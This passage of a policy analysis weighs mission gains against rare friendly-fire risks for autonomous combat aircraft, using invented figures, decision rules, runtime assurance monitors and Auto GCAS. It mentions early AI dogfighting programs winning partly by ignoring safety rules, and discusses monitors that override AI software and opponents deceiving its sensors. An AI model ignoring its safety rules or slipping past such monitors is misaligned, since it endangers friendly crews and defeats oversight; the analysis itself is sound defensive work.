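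Less data is available for existing uncrewed aircraft. The Naval Safety Command's summary chart counts crewed and uncrewed accidents separately but gives one rate for both. The Congressional Research Service lists 81 US aircraft lost or damaged in the war with Iran, of which at least 45 were MQ-9 Reapers, a remotely piloted drone. It gives no flight hours, so we can't tell whether Reapers were easier to shoot down or simply flew more. Commanders may also have sent Reapers where they would not have risked a crew. In that case, the losses partly reflect sensible use of the drone, and an evaluator would be wrong to count them all against it.

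### What the X-62A flights measured

The best-known comparisons between AI and human fighter pilots come from Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In its early simulations, AI programs won all five of their dogfights against human pilots, but the developers had not yet trained them to follow safety guidelines, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). The programs may have won partly because they ignored rules that human pilots have to obey. Five wins are also little evidence of a reliable advantage, because by the method used earlier for clean test records, they are compatible with losing up to 45% of such fights.

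The programme then moved to the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reported that the aircraft made 12 AI-controlled flights against simulated opponents in December 2022, including dogfights and one-on-one engagements beyond visual range. The weapons were also simulated, and a safety pilot was on board to take over. DARPA (2023) reported that the team had no major problems but found some differences from the simulations.

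In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these flights as the first such tests in the air. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the team began with defensive manoeuvres, added offensive ones, and finally flew the two aircraft nose to nose, as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Across 21 test flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

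Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, says the tests proved that non-deterministic AI (software that may respond differently to the same situation) can be used safely in aerospace. The flights show that AI can fly close to a crewed aircraft under test conditions, which simulations alone could not establish, but not how often it would fail. Even if all 21 flights had used the same software without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 13% per flight. The software kept changing, so the evidence for any single version is weaker than that.

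These tests also never required the software to decide whether to shoot at all, which is the decision that matters most for a wrongful engagement, because the only other aircraft in a one-on-one fight is the opponent. A collaborative combat aircraft will have to tell its own crewed wingmen from enemies in crowded airspace. An AI pilot that won every dogfight could still be worse at this than the pilots it beat. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force's test pilot school, told Defense News that dogfighting was an important challenge for trust in autonomy. Dogfighting is a demanding test of flying, but crewed wingmen also need to trust the aircraft not to fire at them.

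### The case for not waiting

The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now also calls itself, argued for speed in an AI strategy issued in January. The strategy describes military AI as a race in which the side that learns and updates its systems fastest will win. Delay is therefore a risk too, even if it doesn't appear in a test report. The department concludes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It doesn't define alignment, which usually means how closely an AI system does what its makers and users intend.

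The department wants officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". It requires them to remove obstacles to rapid fielding, including in test and evaluation, and creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law. Those requirements could include parts of the department's own testing manual. The Navy has since adopted the same trade-off between speed and alignment in its own strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

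Speed is an advantage against an opponent who adapts. Excalibur shells lost most of their accuracy in Ukraine within seven months, so a three-year test programme may certify a weapon for conditions that no longer exist. Fast updates can also make a weapon safer, because an opponent has less time to exploit each flaw.

But this is a reason to repair software quickly, and an air force can do that while still testing it thoroughly before the first deployment. The department's claim that one risk outweighs the other is also very broad. The strategy covers everything from office assistants to software that helps carry out attacks, but it names no particular aircraft and estimates neither risk. Speed could be worth the risk for an office assistant, where a flaw may waste an afternoon, but not for a combat aircraft, where a flaw may kill a friendly crew.

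RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives figures for a civilian version of the argument. It describes a study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the US think tank, who modelled 500 possible futures for self-driving cars in the United States. In one, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and become about 90% safer by 2035. After 40 years they account for 80% of all miles driven, and by 2070 they have saved about 1.1 million lives.

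In the contrasting case, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which reach the market in 2040. Buyers adopt them faster, so they reach the same share of miles in 30 years instead of 40, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives. Waiting did not save more lives in the long run in any of the 500 scenarios. An early start helps because the cars prevent some deaths immediately and improve faster by driving more miles.

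The first of these advantages carries over to a combat aircraft only if the aircraft is safer than the alternative when it enters service. Kalra and Groves assumed a 10% safety advantage, but Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted method for measuring whether a car was safer than a human driver. The example aircraft is not even assumed to be safer. Its estimated rate of wrongful engagements is higher than the crewed aircraft's, and its benefit is that it completes more missions.

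The second advantage is weak for rare failures. If the example air force flew 2,000 missions in the first year, it would meet the dangerous condition 0.1 times on average, so it would probably learn nothing about this flaw from ordinary service. It would learn much more about common problems, such as landing damage. Cars on public roads cover enough miles to reveal many rare problems, but a few hundred military aircraft do not.

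### The case for waiting

Janet Abou-Elias and William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, argue in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* that the January strategy measures success by how fast the military adopts new technology instead of by reliability or performance. The criticism is partly unfair, because the strategy also calls for measures of AI's effect on missions. But it sets no measure of how often the systems fail, and people running a programme that officials rank by speed have little reason to look for failures that would slow it down.

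They also warn that the military has often expected too much of new technology. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Department of Defense and its contractors claimed that one laser-guided bomb was enough for each target. Government auditors later found that the air campaign had used an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided bombs for each target destroyed. The example aircraft would lose its main advantage over crewed aircraft if its completion rate similarly fell short, dropping from 92% in tests to 85% in combat. The 92% comes from 300 test missions, so sampling error alone means that the aircraft's lead could be anywhere from about 400 to 1,000 missions in 10,000.

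Another objection is that even if the averages were accurate, an aircraft that was safer overall could be more dangerous to some people. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If every car had been self-driving and 10% safer, about 33,000 would still have died, and they need not have been the same people. Some would have been killed by errors that no human driver would make. Likewise, an autonomous aircraft might reduce total friendly fire by hitting fewer ground troops, while hitting more of the crewed fighters beside it. The fighter crews could reasonably object that a benefit to other people did not justify the additional danger to them.

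Supporters of early fielding can answer that by keeping the old system, the air force also chooses who dies, and that the troops the new aircraft would have protected have just as strong a claim as the fighter crews. This answer is persuasive when the two groups face similar dangers and the estimates are sound. It is less persuasive if the new danger falls on a small group who had no say in the decision, or if the air force could remove it with a few more months of work.

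Human errors are also supposed to vary more than errors in shared software, but the Gettysburg case complicates this contrast. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that a Navy official told reporters the software problem behind the identification failures affected ships "across the board". The Navy has spent more than $55 million fixing faults in the ships' combat system since the shootdown.

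More than 30 US warships took part in the fighting, and the fault did not lead every crew to shoot down a friendly aircraft. Differences between crews may have protected some of them, but luck or quieter patrols may also have done so. Crewed weapons can share technical flaws, but copies of the same software are more likely than people to respond to those flaws in the same way.

An early failure can also cause delays. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the self-driving car industry and cause the greatest loss of life over time, even if the car involved was relatively safe. She suggested introducing the cars when their performance is somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. A friendly-fire death could lead an air force to ground its autonomous aircraft for years, possibly longer than the testing it had skipped would have taken. But people lose trust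 in crewed weapons too. After the Gettysburg shootdown, details from the aircrew appeared on social media, and investigators found that the crew were upset because they thought nobody was acting to prevent a repeat.

Much of this disagreement is about facts. Air forces can measure whether pilots trust an aircraft, as the US test pilot school began to do during the X-62A programme. They can also measure how quickly software improves in service and whether different crews make the same mistakes under the same conditions. Public and political reactions to a first death are harder to predict. Measurement cannot settle whether fighter crews should accept more danger so that other troops face less.

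### The example against each alternative

The table collects the invented figures for 10,000 missions. The last row includes the 0.6 wrongful engagements that an opponent is expected to cause.

| Option | Completed missions | Expected wrongful engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 8,500 | 0.1 |
| Remotely piloted aircraft | 8,800 | 0.1 |
| Autonomous aircraft, accidents only | 9,200 | 0.2 |
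| Autonomous aircraft, accidents and attacks | 9,200 | 0.8 |

Compared with crewed aircraft, the autonomous aircraft completes 700 more missions and is expected to cause 0.7 more wrongful engagements. If the air force ignores the opponent, the difference in wrongful engagements is only 0.1.

Both comparisons probably make the new aircraft look safer than it is. The crewed figure comes from service records, so it covers wrongful engagements of every kind, including any that an enemy provoked, while the autonomous figure covers only the one scenario that the engineers found. For a fair comparison, an evaluator would have to add an allowance for undiscovered scenarios to the autonomous figure, or compare pilots and software in this scenario alone.

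Suppose engineers need the first year to repair the flaw and retest the software, and the air force would fly 2,000 of the 10,000 missions in that year. If the work takes equally long whether or not the aircraft is in service, fielding it immediately and waiting for the repair differ only in the first year. The aircraft would complete 1,840 missions in that year, while crewed aircraft would complete 1,700. Waiting would therefore mean 140 fewer completed missions, a fifth of the aircraft's advantage across all 10,000.

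Waiting a year would avoid some wrongful engagements. In that first year, the autonomous aircraft would cause an expected 0.04 by accident, compared with 0.02 from all causes for crewed aircraft. If the opponent's 30% chance of discovering the weakness applied to that year, and the air force grounded the aircraft after 100 missions under attack, attacks would add an expected 0.6. Waiting would then avoid about 0.62 wrongful engagements but give up 140 completed missions. If the chance of discovery that year were only 5%, waiting would avoid about 0.12.

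These figures assume that the air force is at war. A combat aircraft's extra missions matter mainly in a conflict, whereas self-driving cars could prevent deaths every year. Most of the aircraft's wrongful engagements would also happen in a conflict, so a low chance of war reduces the benefit and the danger of early fielding roughly equally. In peacetime, an air force could also gain experience by training with the aircraft, without letting it choose targets, while the engineers finish the repair.

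## Combining mission performance and rare failures in one decision

In the invented example, the autonomous aircraft would complete 700 more missions out of 10,000 than crewed aircraft. It would also cause an average of 0.8 wrongful engagements over those missions, from accidents and attacks combined, compared with 0.1 for crewed aircraft. An official deciding whether to approve the aircraft needs a rule for combining these differences. Several rules exist, and they can lead to opposite decisions from the same figures.

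### Expected value and the break-even rate

The most direct rule puts everything on one scale. The official chooses a weight *w*, the number of completed missions they would give up to prevent one wrongful engagement, and scores each option:

score = expected completed missions − *w* × expected wrongful engagements

The option with the highest score wins. Here the new aircraft wins if 700 is greater than *w* × 0.7, which is true for any weight below 1,000. That threshold is the break-even rate, the number of additional completed missions that one additional wrongful engagement would have to outweigh for the decision to change:

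break-even rate = additional completed missions ÷ additional wrongful engagements

Officials only have to decide whether preventing one attack on a friendly aircraft is worth more or less than 1,000 completed missions. They don't need an exact weight, which few of them could defend.

An official could approach that question by estimating how many deaths failed missions cause. Suppose that after one failed mission in 500, the target that should have been destroyed later kills a friendly crew. If each wrongful engagement also kills one crew, an official who cares only about how many crews die would use a weight of 500. The new aircraft then scores 9,200 − 500 × 0.8, or 8,800, and crewed aircraft score 8,450, so the official approves the new aircraft. Someone who thinks it is worse to kill friendly crews than to fail to protect them would use a higher weight. The law may also forbid some trade-offs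 whatever the weight.

Expected value works best when the estimates are sound and an air force makes many similar decisions, so that good and bad luck even out. People often mistake the average for a forecast. The 0.8 in the example is a weighted average of 0.2 expected wrongful engagements if the opponent never finds the flaw (a 70% chance) and 2.2 if they do (a 30% chance). The formula also treats ten wrongful engagements in one day as exactly ten times as bad as one, although ten might end the programme or break up an alliance.

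### A fixed limit on wrongful engagements

Many people would refuse to trade attacks on friendly crews for completed missions. They can instead set a maximum rate of wrongful engagements, *L*, and consider performance only afterwards:

reject every option whose rate exceeds *L*, then choose the remaining option that completes the most missions

Suppose *L* is 1 in 100,000 missions, the same as the crewed rate. The new aircraft's rate is 8 in 100,000, or 2 in 100,000 counting only accidents. Both rates exceed *L*, so the official would reject the aircraft even if it completed every mission.

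A limit is most useful when officials are under pressure to field a system, because a programme can't use a high completion rate to make up for dangerous software. The typical error is to treat the limit as a natural boundary between safe and unsafe. If the limit is 1 in 100,000, an aircraft with a rate of 1.1 is rejected however useful it is, and a programme that has reached 0.9 gets no credit for reducing the rate to 0.1.

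The official also has to decide which estimate to compare with the limit. The example's accident rate could be from 0.6 to 4.7 in 100,000, because the dangerous condition appears so few times in the air force's records. If the official uses the best estimate, chance variation in those records could determine whether the aircraft passes. If they use the top of the range, crewed aircraft fail too, because their record is compatible with a rate of up to 5.6 in 100,000.

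*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for US military AI that resembles a limit on risk without a numerical threshold. It defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system, operating within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. Which risks are unacceptable depends on operational requirements, policy and risk tolerance. The test can therefore be used for very different systems, but two officials could apply it to the same aircraft and disagree.

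They also warn about dividing the work among separate reviewers. A security team might look for familiar software vulnerabilities without checking whether altered sensor data can mislead the AI, while a safety board reviews the machinery without considering an attack. Both would approve the system, and neither would notice the weakness. Separate numerical limits create a similar problem. If one board allows 1 accident in 100,000 missions and another allows 1 successful attack in 100,000, an aircraft can pass both reviews with a combined rate of 2 failures in 100,000, twice what either board intended to allow.

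### The worst tenth and the worst case

An official who worries about disasters but doesn't want an absolute limit can average only the bad outcomes. This measure, which comes from finance, is conditional value at risk:

conditional value at risk = average loss across the worst share *q* of outcomes

If *q* is a tenth, the official averages the worst 10% of possible outcomes. In the example, the opponent has a 30% chance of finding the flaw, so the worst tenth consists entirely of cases in which the opponent finds it. These cases average 2.2 wrongful engagements, compared with 0.1 for crewed aircraft, so the break-even rate is 700 ÷ (2.2 − 0.1), or about 333. An official with a weight of 500 would therefore reject the aircraft they approved using expected value.

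This calculation averages over chance within each case. The official could instead rank the numbers of incidents that might occur. The worst tenth of outcomes would then average nearly four incidents for the new aircraft and one for crewed aircraft, and the break-even rate would be about 250. Programmes need to specify which calculation they use.

Conditional value at risk is most useful when a moderately likely disaster would be hard to recover from, but it relies on the part of the estimate with the least evidence. The result also depends on *q*. It is 0.8, the ordinary average, when *q* is 100%, 1.4 at 50%, and 2.2 at 30% or below.

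Minimax ignores probabilities altogether:

for each option, find the lowest score in any case considered, then choose the option whose lowest score is highest

With a weight of 500, the new aircraft scores 9,100 if the opponent never finds the flaw and 8,100 if they do. Crewed aircraft score 8,450 either way, so an official using minimax keeps them. Minimax is appropriate when the opponent can choose the conditions freely.

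A worst-case rule typically errs by letting the most pessimistic person decide, because anyone who can describe a worse case can change the result, however improbable that case is. The comparison is also unfair if analysts spend months imagining how an enemy might deceive the software but no time on how it might deceive pilots. In the example, the crewed score is the same in both cases only because nobody has estimated a worst case for the crews.

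### Least regret

Rejecting a useful aircraft can also be a serious mistake. The least-regret rule compares each option with what would have been best had the official known what was coming:

regret = best score available in that case − score of the option chosen

The official finds the largest regret each option could cause, then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the opponent never finds the flaw, keeping crewed aircraft causes a regret of 9,100 − 8,450, or 650. If the opponent finds it, fielding the new aircraft causes a regret of 8,450 − 8,100, or 350. The official therefore approves the new aircraft, although the same scores led to its rejection under minimax.

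This rule is useful when people can't agree on probabilities and either mistake would be serious. But its ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available. In the example below, adding a confirmation requirement as a third option changes how the rule ranks the other two.

### Why the assumption about the opponent matters most

The table gives the break-even rate under different assumptions. It keeps the gain at 700 missions throughout, although attacks would also cause some missions to fail.

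| Assumption | Wrongful engagements in 10,000 missions | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents only | 0.2 | 7,000 |
| Accidents and the expected number from attacks | 0.8 | 1,000 |
| Average of the worst tenth of outcomes | 2.2 | 333 |
| The opponent exploits the flaw throughout and nobody fixes it | 200 | About 3.5 |

In the top row of the table, an official would reject the aircraft only if they valued preventing one wrongful engagement at more than 7,000 completed missions, which is most of the planned campaign. In the bottom row, they would approve it only if they valued preventing one at fewer than four completed missions, and hardly anyone would accept so low a value.

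Changing from expected value to the average of the worst tenth reduces the break-even rate by a factor of three. Assuming an opponent who can exploit the flaw indefinitely, instead of one who plays no part, reduces it by a factor of about 2,000. The choice of rule can still change the decision for someone with a weight between 333 and 1,000. But disagreeing about the opponent may move two officials' break-even rates much further apart than using different rules would.

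Even a small chance of the last case has a large effect. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the opponent finds the flaw and the air force never fixes it, a 29% chance that the opponent finds it and the air force fixes it after 100 missions, and a 70% chance that the opponent never finds it. The expected number of wrongful engagements rises from 0.8 to 2.8, and the break-even rate falls to about 260. In the worst tenth, the average rises from 2.2 to 22, and the break-even rate falls to 32. An official with a weight of 500 would now reject the aircraft under both rules.

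A programme would therefore learn more from checking whether it can ground the fleet and repair the software quickly than from debating averages.

### Narrowing the operating envelope

Besides approving or rejecting the aircraft outright, the official could approve it for a narrower operating envelope. Suppose the aircraft may choose targets and fire on its own only in areas that the air force has cleared of friendly aircraft. Everywhere else, the pilot of a crewed fighter must confirm each target, which in effect makes the aircraft a semi-autonomous weapon there. Some targets escape while the aircraft waits for confirmation, so it completes 89% of missions instead of 92%, but the requirement prevents 19 of every 20 wrongful engagements.

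| Option | Completed missions in 10,000 | Expected wrongful engagements | Rate per 100,000 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous aircraft, unrestricted | 9,200 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Autonomous aircraft with confirmation | 8,900 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Crewed aircraft | 8,500 | 0.1 | 1 |

The restricted aircraft meets the limit of 1 in 100,000. It also beats crewed aircraft on both measures, so an official using expected value would prefer it to crewed aircraft whatever weight they gave to wrongful engagements. Compared with the unrestricted aircraft, it completes 300 fewer missions and avoids 0.76 wrongful engagements, which is about 395 missions lost for each wrongful engagement avoided. An official who would give up fewer than 395 missions to avoid one wrongful engagement would still prefer the unrestricted aircraft.

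The next table gives the scores for the three options in each case, again with a weight of 500.

| Case | Unrestricted | With confirmation | Crewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent never finds the flaw | 9,100 | 8,895 | 8,450 |
| They find it, and the air force fixes it after 100 missions | 8,100 | 8,845 | 8,450 |
| They find it, and nobody ever fixes it | −90,900 | 3,895 | 8,450 |

If the official considers only the first two cases, the restricted aircraft is also the best choice under minimax and least regret, with a lowest score of 8,845 and a largest regret of 205. The new option also shows the flaw in the least-regret rule. The largest regret for the unrestricted aircraft rises from 350 to 745, because the air force could now have chosen confirmation, while the largest regret for crewed aircraft stays at 650. The official's preference therefore switches from the unrestricted aircraft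 to crewed aircraft, although neither has changed.

An official who includes the last case and uses minimax would still choose crewed aircraft. If the opponent could exploit the flaw throughout the campaign, even a twentyfold reduction would leave about 10 wrongful engagements. The break-even rate against crewed aircraft would be about 40, much higher than the earlier 3.5 but probably not high enough for most people. The objection is reasonable if the air force cannot ground the fleet. If it can, the last case would be a failure of command, and preventing that failure would sacrifice less than rejecting the aircraft.

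The twentyfold reduction may not hold, because an opponent will also adapt to the confirmation requirement. They might arrange for the confirming pilot to see the same misleading picture as the aircraft. If confirmation prevented 19 of every 20 accidental attacks but only half of those caused by an opponent, the expected number would be 0.31, three times the crewed figure. To meet the limit, the requirement would have to reduce successful attacks about sevenfold. An opponent could also jam the radio link so that no confirmation arrives. The aircraft would then hold its fire, which would cause some missions to fail but would not kill friendly crews.

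### Enforcing the limits with runtime assurance

An air force that restricts an aircraft needs a way to keep the software within the restriction. One option is runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor can override the main software. The monitor can check whether the aircraft is inside a cleared area and whether a valid confirmation has arrived, and block the weapon if neither is true. It can do this even though it may be no better than the main software at telling friends from enemies.

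A monitor of this kind also makes testing easier. To show directly that an aircraft has no more than 1 wrongful engagement in 100,000 missions, the air force would need about 300,000 missions without one. To support a twentyfold reduction, engineers need to show that the protection fails in fewer than 5% of the situations in which the aircraft would otherwise fire on friendly forces. They can create those situations repeatedly in a simulator. If the protection blocks the shot in all of 59 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is just under 5%. This result holds only if the trials resemble combat situations and test the confirming pilot as well as the monitor.

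The Department of Defense lists further benefits in its guidebook. Testers can explore the software's limits more aggressively when a reliable backup can take over. The monitor can also work with any controller that meets its interface requirements, however complex. This could let the US Air Force, which may license software for its collaborative combat aircraft from several companies, keep the same restrictions as the software changed. The department adds that a monitor can verify commands and counter corrupted code, which gives some protection against an attack on the software.

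Despite these benefits, a monitor adds complexity and uses computing power, and engineers have to verify it as well as the system it protects. The department says it is a significant challenge to define a safety boundary with many dimensions and check it in real time. In the example, the map of cleared areas would have to stay accurate as friendly aircraft moved, or the monitor would allow shots it should block. A monitor used across the whole fleet is also a possible source of common-cause failure, since an error in it would remove the protection from every aircraft at once.

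### Certifying one task at a time

Under task-based certification, an air force approves an aircraft for particular tasks as evidence accumulates, much as it qualifies a trainee pilot for one kind of mission before another. The Department of Defense recommends breaking complex tasks into smaller ones, testing each in realistic scenarios, and measuring results such as accuracy, time and safety. Officials withhold certification for any task on which the aircraft has not proved trustworthy enough, and can grant it later.

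Suppose the dangerous condition in the example can arise only on missions near friendly aircraft, which make up half of all missions. The air force could certify the new aircraft for the other 5,000 missions and send crewed aircraft on the rest. If each type of aircraft has the same completion rate on both kinds of mission, the air force would complete 4,600 + 4,250, or 8,850 missions. That is only 50 fewer than with the confirmation requirement, and this flaw would cause no wrongful engagements as long as the two kinds of mission stayed separate.

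In war, an aircraft's task may change during a flight. An aircraft on a reconnaissance flight might meet friendly fighters retreating from an attack, and an enemy who knew which tasks it was certified for could try to force it into a different one. Certification therefore has to cover what the aircraft does when its task changes. The safest response might be to lock its weapons and fly home, though that would leave the fighters without help.

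The Department of Defense also acknowledges practical drawbacks. Realistic scenarios and good metrics take time to develop, testing each task may require significant resources, and judging complex decisions can be subjective. Task-based certification assumes that the system will improve and take on more tasks, which may not be necessary for every aircraft. Commanders who have already built plans around each new certificate might then press officials to grant it.

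### Ranked requirements on the F-16

For more than a decade, the US Air Force has used an automatic monitor with strictly ranked requirements, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, usually because the pilot is disoriented or has lost consciousness in a hard turn. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) describes how the software compares the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain ahead. The software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. When that path touches the mapped terrain, the system performs the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

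The designers set three requirements, in this order:

1. Do no harm. The system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere. It must not prevent the pilot from carrying out the mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

The collision-avoidance system stays inactive if intervening might harm the aircraft or stop the pilot from completing the mission. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* explains that not interfering includes letting pilots fly low, fight other aircraft and attack ground targets. Preventing collisions therefore ranks below avoiding harm to the aircraft and letting the pilot complete the mission.

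Pilots' experience with earlier warning systems helps explain that order. The F-16 had six manual warning systems before Auto GCAS, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Griffin and colleagues write that such systems had to sound early enough for the pilot to react, so they often sounded when there was no danger, and pilots learned to ignore them. Pilots can also switch Auto GCAS off. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which accompanies open-source software for civilian aircraft, makes the general point that a system that constantly interferes provides no benefit once pilots have turned it off.

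The engineers reduced the conflict between the requirements by measuring it. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes tests in which pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their own comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. From these tests, the engineers learned how late an automatic recovery had to begin for pilots not to consider it a nuisance. The system could meet all three requirements by acting between that point and the last moment when the aircraft could still clear the ground, an interval the researchers call the nuisance budget. The researchers also interviewed 15 test pilots, who trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms.

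During testing, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, Airman Magazine reported. If those recoveries were representative, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate was about 1 in 560. The manufacturer credits the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. For comparison, the US Air Force had 34 F-16 accidents of the type the system is meant to prevent between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths (Fabara, 2012). The FAA VAIL Project says that no F-16 with the system had crashed in this way in more than eight years of use.

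The number of saves depends partly on who counts them. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) reported that the Air Force Safety Center attributes three F-22 saves to the technology, while Lockheed Martin considers only one of them definite. In one of the disputed cases, a disoriented pilot was diving towards the Gulf of Mexico when the system sounded a warning at 1,540 feet. He recovered the aircraft himself at 1,430 feet, before the system took control. The warning may well have saved him, but nobody can know what he would have done without it.

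Evidence on nuisance activations is much weaker. A writer for the aviation website Fighter Sweep interviewed current and former F-16 pilots and had yet to meet one who disliked the system, which suggests that it seldom annoys them but doesn't show how often nuisance activations occur. Suppose they occurred once in 1,000 flight hours. A fleet of 600 F-16s, each flying 300 hours a year, would then have 180 nuisance activations a year and, by the manufacturer's count, about one save. Pilots might accept that many brief, harmless climbs for each life saved, but they would accept far fewer if the system interrupted them during an attack. An evaluation should therefore consider the severity of false alarms as well as their frequency.

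A protective system can also lead people to take more risks. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust Auto GCAS too much might fly more aggressively. The cockpit display includes two arrows that move towards each other as the aircraft nears a recovery, and a pilot could use them to judge how close to the ground to fly. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) found that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately, but that this display could change how they flew on operations. Fighter crews might similarly take less care to stay clear of an autonomous wingman if they believed a monitor would always block a mistaken shot.

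Air forces save money by planning for such a monitor early. Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, so installing Auto GCAS requires new wiring, structural work and a special flight computer. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* cites reports from Taiwan suggesting that the work may not be complete until 2028. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in September that the US Navy is also due to begin adding the system to Super Hornets and Growlers already in service.

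Designers of airliner collision warning systems took a different approach to a similar conflict. Katz and colleagues explain that the older system, TCAS, uses many hand-written rules and produces frequent nuisance alerts in busy airspace. It was hard to predict how changing one rule would affect safety and the number of alerts. For its successor, ACAS X, engineers used a computer to find the policy that best balanced safety, nuisance alerts and other operational needs. This method is closer to expected value than to a ranking. It makes good use of small differences but requires a reliable model of how often dangerous encounters occur. Civil aviation can build that model from months of radar tracks, but an air force preparing for its next war has no such record of the enemy.

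A ranking avoids the need for exact weights, but it still requires some numbers. Any automatic manoeuvre might cause harm in some conceivable situation, so a system that followed "do no harm" literally would never act. Designers therefore have to set a fixed limit below which the system ignores the chance of harm.

The F-16 ranking is also harder to apply to a weapon. When Auto GCAS has low confidence, it leaves the pilot in control, as if the system had never been installed. An autonomous wingman that holds its fire when its confidence is low may leave the crewed fighter beside it undefended. An opponent who learned this could try to keep the wingman's confidence low by jamming its link or confusing its sensors. That would take the wingman out of the fight without making it fire on friendly forces.

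## Who may accept the remaining risk, and what the law rules out

Even with a monitor and a narrower operating envelope, the example aircraft would still have some chance of a wrongful engagement, and somebody has to decide whether to accept that risk. In the US military, testers describe the risk, acquisition officials accept it on behalf of the programme, and commanders decide whether to use the aircraft on a particular mission.

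### Who decides what

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the test plans for major programmes and judges whether the results give enough confidence in the system. By law, a major programme can't move to full-rate production until the director has reported to Congress. But the director has no veto, so officials can still buy the aircraft after a critical report. Separating testing from the decision to buy protects the evidence, because testers who also made the decision would have a reason to report results that supported it.

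The military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, requires an official to formally accept each known risk before the programme exposes anyone to it. The standard's matrix grades the risk, and the department's acquisition policy determines how senior the official must be.

| Who | What they decide |
|---|---|
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Whether the test plan is adequate, and what to report about the results |
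| Programme manager | Whether to accept a Low or Medium risk |
| Programme executive officer, who oversees several programmes | Whether to accept a Serious risk |
| Component acquisition executive, the service's most senior buyer | Whether to accept a High risk |
| Three senior Pentagon officials | Whether an autonomous weapon system may enter development and, later, service |
| Combatant commander | Whether to use an approved aircraft in an operation |

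In the example, accidents and attacks together cause 8 wrongful engagements in 100,000 missions. That is a Serious risk, so the programme executive officer could accept it. If the opponent already knew of the flaw, the aircraft would fire on friendly forces in 2% of missions. That risk would be High, so the acquisition executive would have to decide whether to accept it. A safety team that left enemy action to its security colleagues would not count these attacks, so it would never refer the decision to the acquisition executive.

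Congress may weaken the separation between testers and users. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would give a new command for robotic and autonomous systems its own authority over operational testing, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Testers inside the command would probably understand its missions better and work faster, but they would report to a commander whose plans may already depend on the aircraft.

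### Why a commander may accept more in war

US joint doctrine distinguishes risk to mission from risk to force. Risk to mission is the danger that an operation will not achieve its objective. The Joint Staff's manual on risk uses "risk to force" mainly for the danger of wearing down the military's ability to supply and sustain its units, but commanders often use the term for the losses they expect. An attack on a friendly aircraft adds to the risk to force. An attack on civilians fits neither category well, although it may damage the mission.

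Suppose a commander has to send crewed fighters on a strike. The chance that the enemy shoots one down is 3% without autonomous escorts and 1% with them. If the enemy knows about the flaw, there is also a 2% chance that an escort fires on a fighter, which cancels the benefit. But if there is only a 30% chance that the enemy knows, the added risk is 0.6%, for a total of 1.6%, and the commander can reasonably send the escorts. On a peacetime training flight with live weapons, there is no enemy attack to prevent, so even an accidental firing rate of 2 in 100,000 is hard to justify.

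The programme office also decides for the whole fleet, for years ahead, without knowing the missions, whereas a commander knows where friendly aircraft will be tonight and what will happen if the escorts do not fly. But each flight gives the enemy another chance to discover the flaw, and other commanders' crews will bear much of that danger. A commander whose superiors judge him on tonight's strike may give that danger too little weight.

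In a September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons, the Pentagon told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Approving officials are to issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk. Vincent's *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026) reports a correction to what appears to be the same memo, so some details may have changed.

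The memo does not apply to combat aircraft, but a time-limited approval could suit one, because officials would have to review the risk again when the approval expires. The memo also requires a signed explanation for every rejected request. If approvals need no such explanation, an unsure official will find it easier to approve.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

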